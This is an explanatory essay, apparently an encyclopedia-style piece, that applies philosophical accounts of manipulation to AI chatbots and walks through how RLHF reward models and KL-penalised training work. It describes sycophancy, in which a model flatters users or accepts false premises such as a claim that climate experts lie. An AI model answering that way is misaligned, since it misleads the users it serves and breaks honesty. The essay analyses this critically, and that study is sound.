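# Philosophical criteria for manipulation, applied to persuasive and sycophantic AI

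## What counts as manipulation, and how a chatbot learns from human feedback

In ethics, manipulation is a way of getting a person to believe, want or do something that differs from both reasoning with them and forcing them. The word comes from the Latin *manus*, hand. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) dates the earliest English record of its psychological sense to 1828, and philosophers began publishing papers on its meaning only in the 1970s. The subject now extends to artificial intelligence, since a chatbot can argue a person into a view or flatter them into keeping one. Whether either counts as manipulation depends on what manipulation is and on how the chatbot comes to answer as it does.

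### Persuasion, deception and coercion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses a running example in which Tonya plans to do Y and Irving wants her to do X instead. Irving has tried reasoning with her, without success, and is unwilling to use force. He might charm her until she wants to please him by doing X, or exaggerate the advantages of X and the drawbacks of Y. He might also make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his advice, or let her know that if she does Y he will sulk and withdraw his friendship. Each of these could reasonably be called manipulation, yet they have little in common on the surface. Exaggeration is close to lying and the threat to sulk is close to coercion, while charm needs neither a falsehood nor a threat.

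Irving first tried rational persuasion, which influences people by giving them reasons they can weigh. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, illustrates it with Rick, a charity worker who asks Valerie for a donation and points out the moral reasons she has to help people in need. Cody, who makes Valerie choose between her money and her life, coerces her. Both men are open about wanting her money, but Cody takes away her option of keeping both her money and her life, while Rick leaves her options unchanged. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that manipulation also leaves a person's options unchanged, but corrupts the way the person chooses among them.

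Defining manipulation as any influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion would include too much. People who smile at a clerk or dress well for a job interview influence others without offering reasons or making threats, but few would call them manipulative.

Deception is an unreliable test for manipulation, because people can manipulate without deceiving and some lies are hardly manipulative. Cohen describes a flatterer who needs help from a woman he knows will do almost anything for people who praise her. He praises her at every opportunity, but only for things he truly finds good, so he manipulates her without lying. In another of Cohen's cases, a person who is in no hurry asks to go ahead in the queue for a photocopier "because I have to make some copies". The statement is true and is phrased as a reason, but it gives no real reason to let the person go first. Cohen also imagines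 a grumpy man who is asked for directions to the market and says he doesn't know the way, because he wants to avoid a conversation. He has lied, but he has hardly manipulated the passer-by, since he has no plan to use him and has given no thought to how his mind works. Todd reaches a similar verdict about a man at a fork in the road who sends travellers bound for Pinsk to Minsk instead. Todd suspects that they would feel duped on learning the truth, but probably not manipulated, because the trick required no special knowledge of them.

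Some philosophers have placed manipulation on a scale of pressure, with rational persuasion at the bottom and coercion at the top. This fits Irving's threat to sulk, but it doesn't account for a person who merely mentions the preferred option first. The scale can also misorder cases that do involve pressure. Cohen compares a gang member who threatens to beat a stranger unless he gets the stranger's shoes with a rich man who, for his own amusement, offers a million dollars for them on the spot. Many people would find the million harder to refuse, even though the threat is coercive and the offer is at most manipulative.

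Writers on AI have mostly adopted the contrast between manipulation and persuasion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often use "manipulation" for influencing someone toward a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and "rational persuasion" for honest argument that leads people to endorse their new beliefs as their own. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines harmful manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, and treats deception, the deliberate causing of false beliefs, as a special case. Cohen's grumpy man is a counterexample to the claim that deception is a special case of harmful manipulation, if one shares Cohen's intuition about him. The word "deliberately" is a larger problem, because it is far from obvious what a language model does deliberately.

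Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Some define it as hidden influence, others as tricking someone into a faulty state of mind, and others as influence by someone who does not care whether it gives the target good reasons. Cohen doubts that any definition will succeed.

### Which influences are manipulative, and why manipulation is wrong

A theory of manipulation has to answer two questions that are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them the identification question (which influences are manipulative) and the evaluation question (when manipulation is wrong, and why). Suppose Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, an FBI interrogator, plays on her emotions until she reveals where it is. Irving manipulates her, and he seems justified in doing it. Someone who defined manipulation as wrongful influence would have to deny either that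 he manipulates her or that he is justified.

The two answers still constrain each other. If every influence apart from persuasion and coercion counts as manipulation, and manipulation is never permissible, then the smile at the counter is forbidden too, which almost nobody believes. An account of what manipulation is can also suggest what is wrong with it. Claudia Mills said that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", things that move a person whether or not they justify anything. Massimo Renzo has developed a related idea using Kant's principle that one must not treat a person merely as a means. On Renzo's view, the manipulator uses the target's ability to reason rather than bypassing it. Tonya still deliberates and decides, and Irving's plan makes use of her deliberation. For Renzo, this idea helps explain both what manipulation is and why it wrongs people.

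### Reprogrammed people, and the three criteria

Philosophers who write about free will also use "manipulation" for something much more drastic, often called global manipulation, which replaces most or all of a person's values at once or fixes them in advance. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr) describes two of the standard cases, both from Alfred Mele. In the first, Sally goes to bed one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants those of a contented killer. She wakes with a desire to kill her neighbour, reflects on it, finds that it fits her values perfectly, and acts on it. In the second, a goddess named Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of the universe and its laws, and she creates a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie,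 who will bring the event about.

These cases are the basis of an argument about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. The first premise is that Sally or Ernie is not responsible for the act in question. The second is that they do not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe. If both premises are true, ordinary people in such a universe are not responsible for anything they do.

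A philosopher who wants to excuse Ernie and still hold everyone else responsible must find a difference between them. The difference is Diana's control over what he does. She finished her work before he was born, and nobody lied to him, threatened him or tampered with his mind once he had one. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) surveys several philosophers' attempts to say exactly what that control consists in. Marcela Herdova argues that Ernie is Diana's tool, and one of the typical marks of a tool she lists is that he would have done something else had Diana wanted something else. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias argue that the causal source of Ernie's act is Diana's decision and not his own. They define the causal source, roughly, as the earlier variable whose link to the act holds most reliably and under the widest range of conditions.

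In this way, a debate about brain surgery and goddesses supplies two criteria for everyday influence. Its far-fetched cases leave out the lies, threats and bad reasoning found in ordinary ones, so the influencer's control is the only explanation left. Combined with the idea of using a person as a means, which comes from the literature on everyday manipulation, these cases yield the following.

- Means criterion: an influencer manipulates a target when it uses the target, and in particular the target's own reasoning, as a means to the influencer's end.
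- Counterfactual-control criterion: an influencer manipulates a target when the target would have done something else had the influencer wanted something else.
- External-cause criterion: an influence is manipulation when the source of the target's act lies outside the target.

The second and third criteria are borrowed from a different debate, which should matter when we apply them to ordinary cases. Herdova, Deery and Nahmias were asking when a person is free or responsible, and Herdova does not claim that any single item on the list is necessary or sufficient for being a tool. Todd gives another reason to be careful when moving between the debate about freedom and responsibility and the one about ordinary manipulation. Neuroscientists who steer a man through a chip in his brain manipulate him in the way an engineer manipulates the controls of a machine, but it would be odd to call them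 manipulative people for that reason. A criterion might describe this kind of control very well and still misdescribe Irving.

Two of the criteria refer to an influencer's goal or desire, and the third requires tracing an act back to its causes. Applying any of them to a chatbot means examining how it was trained.

### From predicting text to pleasing raters

A chatbot begins as a language model, a large neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, engineers run the network over an enormous quantity of text. After each prediction, they adjust its internal numbers slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting model is very good at continuing text, which is different from answering a person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from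 one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in an internet gambling law.

Training on human feedback is meant to close this gap by adjusting the model to produce more of the answers people rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI used an early and influential version to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about forty contractors, who first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's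 answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A person who judges answers in this way is called a rater. Each ranking can be broken down into pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one.

No company can have a person read every answer a model produces in training, so the next step is to build a substitute. The reward model is a second network. It takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number, the reward *r*(*x*, *y*). To connect these numbers with what raters chose, engineers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer *y* to answer *y′*:

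$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out that the Elo ratings of chess players rest on the same model. The gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one will beat the other.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 0.73, which predicts that about 73 raters in 100 will prefer A. If the scores were equal, the prediction would be 50 in 100. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1.

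Fitting the reward model reverses this process, working from recorded choices to scores. For each comparison, the training procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picked A, the penalty is about 0.31. If the rater picked B, it is about 1.31, and the procedure pushes the two scores closer together. Over thousands of comparisons, the scores come to reflect how often raters prefer one kind of answer to another, but not why, because the data are the same whether a rater chose an answer for being correct or for being pleasant.

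In the last stage the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels at all. Left unchecked, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so engineers usually add a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as

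$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here π is the model in training, expressed as the probabilities it gives to possible answers, and π_base is the model before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_base, and β sets the strength of the optimisation. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability for each answer is the original probability multiplied by *e* raised to the power β*r*, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose answers A and B from the earlier example are the only two possible, and the starting model gives each of them half the time. The trained model then gives A 73 per cent of the time with β at 1 and 95 per cent of the time with β at 3, although the raters' preference for A is the same in both cases.

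Engineers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the improved model and fitting a new reward model to them. Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process after pretraining, alongside training on example instructions and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference training is still the part that most shapes a model's style and the subtler qualities people like in an answer.

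Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values more broadly. The people whose ratings train a model are often not the people who later use it, though they can be if a company trains on its own users' reactions. The procedure they describe rewards the model for its answer, and nobody tells the model what a user should end up believing or doing.

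Such training can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user beyond what accuracy or sound judgement supports. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a user who asks, "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" A sycophantic model would accept the false premise and list motives the experts might have for lying, when it should explain why the premise is wrong. Cohen's flatterer praised a woman because he needed her help, but it is much harder to say what purpose the sycophantic reply serves or what, if anything, it is meant to get the user to do.

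## Using a person as a means

The means criterion defines manipulation as using a person as a means. Cohen's flatterer uses a woman this way when he relies on her fondness for praise to get her help. But a man who asks a passer-by for directions also uses her, for her knowledge of the streets, and nobody objects. The criterion has to distinguish these two cases.

### Means and mere means

The underlying moral idea is Kant's Formula of Humanity, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* quotes it as requiring us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in anyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Most of the difficulty is in interpreting "merely". People use builders, doctors and volunteers in vaccine trials all the time, and the formula allows this. Kant's example of forbidden use is a man who borrows money on a promise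 to repay it, knowing that he never will. The lender cannot possibly agree to what the borrower is doing, since the lender agreed to a loan and the borrower is simply taking the money.

Fleur Jongepier and Jan Willem Wieland consider several definitions of "merely" in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). A researcher who forces people into a vaccine trial uses them merely as a means even if they know exactly what is going on, so the definition can't require that we keep people in the dark. It also can't require that we carry on despite their protests, because Kant's lender is used merely as a means and doesn't protest, since he doesn't know there is anything to protest about.

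Lack of consent seems a better test, but Jongepier and Wieland challenge it with an example adapted from the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld. A company called Oxbridge Analytica profiles people's moral principles in order to get a fascist elected, and asks for their consent. Frank thinks it over carefully and consents because he approves of the cause. The company doesn't care whether anyone consents, and it treats Frank exactly as it treats everyone else, so it seems odd to say that his consent keeps the company from using him merely as a means.

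For reasons like this, Kleingeld (2020) focuses on the person who uses another. On her account, we use people merely as a means unless we make our use of them conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on their genuine consent. She has since defended this reading of Kant in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (Kleingeld, 2024). A doctor who treats patients partly to earn a living uses them, but not merely as a means if the doctor would stop when they refused. Likewise, the man asking for directions does not use the passer-by merely as a means if he would walk on when she shook her head.

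Many wrongs besides manipulation involve using a person as a means. A thief uses a victim's money and a researcher uses unwilling subjects, both without caring about consent, yet neither needs to manipulate anyone. The difference must lie in which part of the person the manipulator uses.

### Reasons as levers, and reasoning as a means

Mills defines a manipulator as someone who tries to change another person's beliefs and desires with bad reasons disguised as good ones, knowing that they are bad. The manipulator treats reasons as tools for causing these changes, and for such a person, Mills wrote in 1995, "a bad reason can work as well as, or better than, a good one" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

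Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, borrows much from Mills but objects that some manipulators offer no reasons at all. In one of his examples, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door. He ended up lecturing from the hallway, though nobody had given him a reason to go there. Noggle therefore extends the idea of a lever to beliefs, desires and emotions, each of which has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move one of these away from what they take to be its ideal setting for the target.

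Massimo Renzo's account, published in 2025, is about the capacity that takes the reasons in. The argument has five steps.

1. A manipulator intentionally interferes with the target's efforts to respond to reasons for action. The target then fails to do what there is reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason.
2. The manipulator leaves the target's ability to respond to reasons in working order, and the manipulator's plan depends on it.
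3. The manipulator thereby puts that ability to work for an end that the manipulator has set.
4. This ability is central to what Kant meant by humanity.
5. A manipulator therefore uses the target's humanity merely as a means, which is what Kant's formula forbids.

Renzo's view differs from its rivals mainly in claiming that the target's reasoning stays in working order. Many philosophers have said that manipulation bypasses reason, and they usually illustrate this with a subliminal message that makes cinema-goers buy a drink without thinking. Real subliminal advertising probably isn't nearly that powerful. If it were, most people would call it manipulation, but Renzo's account would exclude it because the advertiser's plan makes no use of anyone's deliberation. The account excludes Skinner's walk to the hallway for the same reason, at least if his students really conditioned him and he did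 not just decide that he lectured better from there. Few everyday cases are like these, however. None of the tactics that Irving might try on Tonya, from charm to sulking, would stop her from thinking about what to do.

Renzo's opening claim is harder to interpret, because "reasons" can mean several things. Suppose Tonya wrongly believes that her medicine is poison, and Irving tricks her into taking it. The facts give her reason to take it, but her beliefs give her reason not to. Renzo can reply that she takes it for the wrong reason, but which reasons are wrong also depends on whether we go by the facts or by her beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an unsolved problem for every account of manipulation as interference with a person's responses to reasons.

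### The marks of a tool

Marcela Herdova (2021), writing in the debate about free will, considers what makes one person another's tool. De Marco and Cyr reproduce her list of six typical marks. In the table below, A is B's tool. The table divides the marks into use and control, which Herdova does not do, to show how much of the list bears on the means criterion.

| Mark of a tool | What it concerns |
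|---|---|
| B intentionally ensures that A acts in certain ways, covertly, without A's consent, and not just by omission | Control |
| B has a stake in A's acting in these ways | Use |
| A would not have acted in these ways, or had the same psychology, if B had not intentionally brought it about | Control |
| If B had wanted A to do or think something else, A would have done so | Control |
| B bypasses A's rational faculties, or arranges things so that they recommend only one option, or gives A faculties that suit B's ends | Both |
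| The relationship runs one way: A does not shape B's behaviour or psychology, or even allow B to do all this | Control |

Only the entry on B's stake in the outcome is purely about using A. The entry on rational faculties combines bypassing them, which Renzo rules out, with setting up a situation in which A's reasoning leads where B wants, which is very close to his own view. The other four describe power that B could have over A without wanting anything from A.

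Herdova claims that enough of these marks together can remove a person's freedom or responsibility, or at least greatly reduce it. De Marco and Cyr test this with two cases. In the first, psychologists give kind Sally the values of a killer so that she will kill her neighbour George, but they do it badly and she kills another neighbour, Henry, instead. They have no stake in Henry's death and did not intentionally ensure it, so most of the marks are missing. Yet Sally hardly seems more responsible for killing Henry than she would have been for killing George. In the second case, Carl has given up snacks for six months. A manipulator flashes subliminal messages at him that produce a resistible urge to snack about once a day, and he gives in about one time in twenty. Five of the six marks apply, which makes Carl look more like a tool than Sally.

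This objection seems strong against a theory of responsibility but weaker against an account of manipulation. The psychologists certainly tampered with Sally, but it is natural to deny that they used her to kill Henry, since they did not want him to die. Using someone as a means is relative to a plan, and an influence can lead a person to do terrible things that were not part of anyone's plan.

### Iago, a worried friend, a nagging teenager and a salesperson

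Shakespeare's Iago is the stock example of a manipulator. He sets out to destroy Othello by convincing him that his wife, Desdemona, has been unfaithful with Cassio. Noggle describes him as doing this mostly by insinuation. He draws Othello's attention to things that don't matter, so that a misplaced handkerchief that turns up in Cassio's possession begins to look like proof. Othello weighs the evidence, concludes that Desdemona is guilty and kills her. The means criterion fits this case very well, because Iago's plan depends on Othello responding to evidence and consists largely of Othello's own thinking.

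It is harder to explain how manipulation uses a person when it is meant to help her. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into staying away, perhaps by falsely telling her that the partner has found someone else. The end he serves seems to be hers, so it is unclear how he can be using her for his own. Renzo replies that Irving has made her happiness his end but does not treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it. He therefore still imposes an end on her, even though that end is for her to get what she wanted. Jongepier and Wieland similarly conclude that a man who gets your money with a false promise has used you, even if he gives all of it to a charity you care about.

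The reply works, but it requires very little for an influencer to have an end of his own. If Irving has one whenever he wants Tonya to get what she wants, then so does a friend who tells her the truth about her partner. Having an end therefore no longer distinguishes manipulation from good advice, and the distinction has to depend on the interference with her reasoning.

The means criterion does not depend on concealment, so it can apply to open tactics, which definitions of manipulation as hidden influence have trouble with. A teenager who nags for a new phone makes no secret of wanting one, and the target of a guilt trip usually knows what the other person wants. Noggle imagines that Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn and she would like Lebanese food, so Hansel, who wants Chinese, sulks. He tells her nothing new about his preferences, but counts on her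 sympathy to make her give them more weight than they deserve that evening. His sulking is meant to work through her deliberation, by making it go wrong. A guilt trip has the same structure, with excessive guilt in place of sympathy.

Nagging fits less well. A parent who buys the phone to get some peace has responded sensibly to a real reason, namely that the nagging will otherwise continue. In a 2025 book, Noggle suggests that such pressure works through akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. On this account, the parent still thinks the phone is a bad idea but buys it anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this explanation will convince people. Even if it does, wearing down a parent's ability to act on a judgement differs from using that judgement.

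The most damaging counterexample to the criterion as it stands is an honest salesperson who wants her commission. She finds out what a customer needs, describes a suitable car accurately, mentions its faults, and relies on the customer to see that it is a good buy. She uses the customer's reasoning as a means to her end, and her whole plan depends on it, but she does not manipulate the customer. Two of the ideas already introduced would excuse her. On Renzo's account, she does not make the customer respond badly to reasons. On Kleingeld's, she does not use the customer merely as a means, as long as she would, on principle, accept a refusal.

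These repairs give different results in some cases. A salesperson who gives only good reasons, but would have used threats if those reasons had failed, passes Renzo's test and fails Kleingeld's. A conjuror who misdirects his audience's attention and leads their reasoning astray, but only because they want him to, fails Renzo's test and passes Kleingeld's. Most people would hesitate to call the salesperson's good reasons manipulative, which suggests that Renzo's repair is better for identifying manipulation. Kleingeld's helps to explain why the conjuror does nothing wrong.

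A salesperson who is honest in every sentence may still be at fault. Breakey (2023) discusses Anna, who argues with Bob for a conclusion she believes, using only accurate and relevant reasons. She withholds other facts because she thinks they would mislead him. Breakey argues that she is guilty of rational manipulation, even though she is trying to lead Bob to the truth. A car dealer who left out a known fault to make a sale would have a much weaker excuse than Anna.

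Noggle holds that an advertiser who honestly believes in a product, even mistakenly, does not manipulate customers, even if the advertisement works by non-rational means. He compares the advertiser to an eccentric who preaches that the earth is flat but is not lying, because he believes it. Some readers find this hard to accept, since the customers may end up with the same false ideas as a cynical advertiser's customers. Noggle answers that such people can be open to other moral criticism without being manipulators.

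### Does the wrong lie in the using?

A common view is that manipulation is wrong because it violates autonomy, a person's capacity to run their own life. Sunstein's *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives a Kantian version, in which manipulation deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. Sarah Buss (2005) argued that autonomy has relatively little to do with why manipulation is wrong. She points out that manipulators normally rely on the target's ability to choose and do not take it away, so it is hard to see how they undermine autonomy. She also denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulation. Courtship, for instance, often involves a good deal of manipulation and may even require some, but few people would want to do without romantic love.

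The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes replies to both points. A person with false beliefs can still choose their ends but will be worse at achieving them, and it is reasonable to count this as a loss of some form of autonomy. As for courtship, a defender of autonomy can say that manipulation is not wrongful if an autonomous person would agree to it.

Renzo agrees with Buss's observation about choice, so it threatens his account much less. He thinks the manipulator can use the target's agency because that agency survives. Her example of courtship is a bigger problem for him, because it suggests that people can use one another's reasoning in this way without doing wrong. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, goes further and argues that no wrong-making feature, whether deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of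 manipulation. If he is right, manipulation is not even wrong other things being equal. The means criterion could still describe what manipulators do, but Kant's formula could no longer condemn all of them.

Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, rejects a more basic assumption, held by most philosophers, that they can explain what makes manipulation wrong without mentioning any other wrong. They usually point to its effect on practical reasoning. Gibert's Reductive View is that the wrong is "nothing over and above the wrong of infringing other rights". This view is plausible for one of Noggle's examples, in which a swindler poses as a police officer and gets a woman to withdraw her savings. Her right to her money seems to explain why he wrongs her, without any theory of levers or means.

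Critics answer that Gibert must find an infringed right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, and give independent reasons to believe that the right exists. This could be hard in another of Noggle's examples, in which Jill is afraid of losing her job. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of the possible lay-offs to make her too anxious to resist him. He takes nothing from her and may say nothing false. One could say Jill has a right not to have her anxieties exploited, but that looks very much like a right not to be manipulated. Renzo's account more readily explains the wrong, because Jack is using her fear to make her deliberate badly for his benefit.

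### Microtargeted voters

Political microtargeting means analysing people's personal data to send them tailored political messages. Jongepier and Wieland describe two experiments in which Brahim Zarouali and colleagues (2020) inferred from participants' writing whether they were introverts or extraverts, then showed them invented political advertisements. In one experiment, extraverts responded better to an advertisement for a Dutch green party when its language was confident and commanding. In the other, introverts responded more strongly to a frightening message about the country's safety, and extraverts to an enthusiastic one.

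It is uncertain whether such methods change elections. Jongepier and Wieland want an objection that holds either way, because a party that tries to exploit voters and fails has still treated them badly. They start from Kleingeld's view that using people without caring about their genuine consent is using them merely as a means. Caring takes more than having the right thought, so they list eleven ways to fall short. The list runs from failing to notice a person at all to tricking them into consenting, or into serving one's purpose without consenting. In between are failures such as not informing them, not asking them and making it hard for them to object.

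According to Jongepier and Wieland, a political party needs voters' consent to giving it their vote. Asking them to consent to manipulation would be of little use, since the warning would probably spoil the effect. A party that cared about consent to the vote would tell people what it stands for and let them decide, but microtargeting makes it easy to avoid doing this. Alice dislikes immigration, so she sees an advertisement in which a politician promises to curb it. Bob, who is more progressive, sees one in which the same politician promises to fight discrimination against immigrants in the job market. Neither promise has to be a lie, but each voter gets a misleading idea of the politician's priorities. Jongepier and Wieland call this the chameleon effect, and they argue that a party using it tricks people into giving away their votes.

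The argument is convincing about Alice and Bob. It is less convincing about the green party's advertisement if the party only describes the same policies to extraverts in bolder language. The party may not care what voters think, but it is not clear that it has tricked them. Jongepier and Wieland accept that microtargeting could in principle be harmless, for example when it encourages uninterested citizens to vote for whomever they like. They think this is unlikely enough in practice that a ban would not be an overreaction.

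Jongepier and Wieland also consider an objection to basing the case on consent. Some requests are wrong whatever the answer, such as asking the first woman who walks into a meeting to make the coffee. Similarly, microtargeting may simply be a bad way to treat people, in which case consent is a distraction. Jongepier and Wieland disagree with each other about how to respond.

Their account is useful for assessing organisations because it concerns an attitude that a company or party can show in its conduct. They add that a party that pays an advertiser for every extra vote, and prefers not to know how the advertiser gets them, can still be using voters merely as a means. But the account explains how influencers wrong people without distinguishing manipulation from other wrongs, since it would apply equally to a party that stole ballot papers. To describe manipulation, the means criterion also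 needs a condition about the target's reasoning.

### An end and a plan

Under the means criterion, an influencer manipulates someone only if they have an end, selfish or kind, and plan to achieve it by getting the target's reasoning to go wrong. An honest salesperson also relies on the customer's reasoning to achieve an end, but does not plan to distort it. Influence that distorts someone's judgement without being part of such a plan is not manipulation on this criterion, however much harm it does. Applying the criterion to a chatbot therefore depends on whether a model can have ends and, if it was trained on people's approval, on who would be using whom.

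## Counterfactual control over what a person does

The counterfactual-control criterion concerns an influencer's power to carry out a plan for someone, which may be very limited even when the plan exists. Suppose a target does act A under an influence, and the influencer wanted A. The criterion counts the influence as manipulation if the target would have done a different act, B, had the influencer wanted B. Herdova treats this dependence as one of several typical marks of a tool, but the criterion uses it alone to define manipulation.

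Two examples from the political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) illustrate counterfactual control, in which what a person does depends on what someone else wants. A man on a street corner commands all drivers to keep to the right, and they do, but they would still have kept right if he had wanted them to keep left. At a junction where most cars go straight, a policeman orders drivers to turn, and they do. They would have turned the other way if he had wanted them to. Only the policeman controls the traffic, but nobody would call him a manipulator, so control may not be enough for manipulation.

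### Measuring control

Most influence only makes an act more likely, so it helps to have a version of the criterion that comes in degrees. A simple measure subtracts one chance from another:

$$C = P(A \mid \text{influencer aims at } A) - P(A \mid \text{influencer aims at } B)$$

Suppose Tonya is deciding whether to take a job abroad, and Irving wants her to stay. He uses charm and guilt, and the chance that she stays is 0.80. If he had wanted her to leave, he would have used the same tactics to get her to go, and the chance that she stayed would have been 0.10. His control over whether she stays is 0.80 − 0.10, or 0.70. A score of 0 would mean that his wishes make no difference to what she does, and a score of 1 would mean that she always does what he wants.

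Both figures must come from changing only Irving's aim. If he wanted whatever Tonya had already decided on, her choices would match his wishes perfectly even though he had no control over them.

Dahl measured power in much the same way, except that he compared acting with not acting. His student Jones has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request doesn't change that chance, Dahl has no power over Jones by that means. If a threat to fail him raises it to 99 in a hundred, Dahl's power is 0.98. Suppose Tonya, left alone, would have stayed with a chance of 0.30. Irving's power in Dahl's sense is 0.80 − 0.30, or 0.50. The remaining 0.20 of his control comes from what he could have done, but never did, to make her leave.

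Whether someone has this control depends on which acts count as B. If B is just not doing A, control is very easy to have. People who ask for a favour and get it usually wouldn't have got it if they hadn't wanted it, because they wouldn't have asked. If B can be any act, hardly anyone has control except Diana, the goddess who designed Ernie. A grandmother who gets her grandson to visit by hinting at her loneliness probably has no way of making him change careers. The measure therefore makes sense only for a choice between specified acts. Dahl had a similar difficulty comparing his power to get ten students to a Friday examination with the power of the New Haven police to stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He thought any answer would be arbitrary unless one was ready to treat the two relationships as comparable.

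### Keeping a person on course

Gideon Yaffe gave an early account of this kind in 2003, which De Marco and Cyr discuss in detail. Yaffe imagines someone who confines a child to a dark room from a very early age to make him docile and unlikely ever to rise against a certain monarch. A second child, the Unlucky, grows up in the same conditions through misfortune, without anyone intending the result. The two children could end up with the same character, but Yaffe holds that only the first has lost freedom to a manipulator.

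The difference is what would have happened if either child had started to turn out differently. A manipulator of this kind tracks how the target comes to respond to reasons. If the first child had begun to show an interest in rebellion, his captor would have taken steps to correct him, whereas the Unlucky would have developed in another direction. Yaffe says that "fewer lives are available" to the first child. The captor must be able as well as willing to make such corrections. In one variation, the monarch is determined to prevent a rescue but has too little control over his servants to stop one, and Yaffe denies that this monarch undermines the child's freedom.

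Someone may be able to keep a person behaving in one way without being able to make him behave in another. Suppose a captor knows how to break a child's spirit but not how to make him brave. He could correct every sign of defiance, but he couldn't turn the child into a rebel if he wanted to. He meets Yaffe's condition but has little counterfactual control over whether the child becomes submissive or rebellious.

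De Marco and Cyr call a manipulator "online" if he monitors the target after the first intervention, stands ready to intervene again, and could fairly reliably succeed. They doubt that this is essential because of Mele's case of Sweet Sally, a kind woman to whom psychologists give, overnight, the values of Chuck, a man who enjoys killing. When Chuck was younger, he had misgivings about torturing animals and freely set out to overcome those misgivings. By the time they kill, Chuck and Sally value much the same things and may be equally able to deliberate, yet many people judge that Chuck is responsible and Sally is not.

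Now suppose the psychologists die as soon as they finish operating. Nobody watches Sally the next day or could correct her if she had second thoughts. De Marco and Cyr consider dead manipulators generally "offline." But Sally seems no freer than she would if the psychologists had lived.

They suggest Yaffe could reply that very powerful manipulators can do their tracking in advance, by foreseeing what could lead the target astray and planning the operation around it. The counterfactual-control criterion needs a similar adjustment. We must ask what Sally would have done if the psychologists had wanted something else when they operated. Asking about their wishes that afternoon makes little sense, because they were already dead. If they had wanted her to bake George a pie when they operated, they would have implanted different values, and she would presumably have baked one.

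The criterion was originally meant to explain Sally's innocence by someone else's control over her, but here it is used to define manipulation. In a version of the case without psychologists, Natalie is as kind as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm over her house changes her values in the same way, and she too kills her neighbour. Many people would excuse her as readily as Sally, though no one controlled her. This is a problem for the original explanation but not for a definition of manipulation, since a storm doesn't manipulate anyone.

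### The intervener who does nothing

In 1969, Harry Frankfurt published a kind of case in which someone has control over a person's choice but doesn't use it. In De Marco and Cyr's version, a neuroscientist secretly monitors Frank's brain and wants him to make a certain choice. If Frank were not going to make it, the neuroscientist would step in to make sure he did. Frank makes the choice for his own reasons, so the neuroscientist never intervenes. Frankfurt's cases have persuaded many philosophers that a person can be responsible for an act even if they could not have done otherwise, since Frank would have deliberated in the same way if nobody had been watching.

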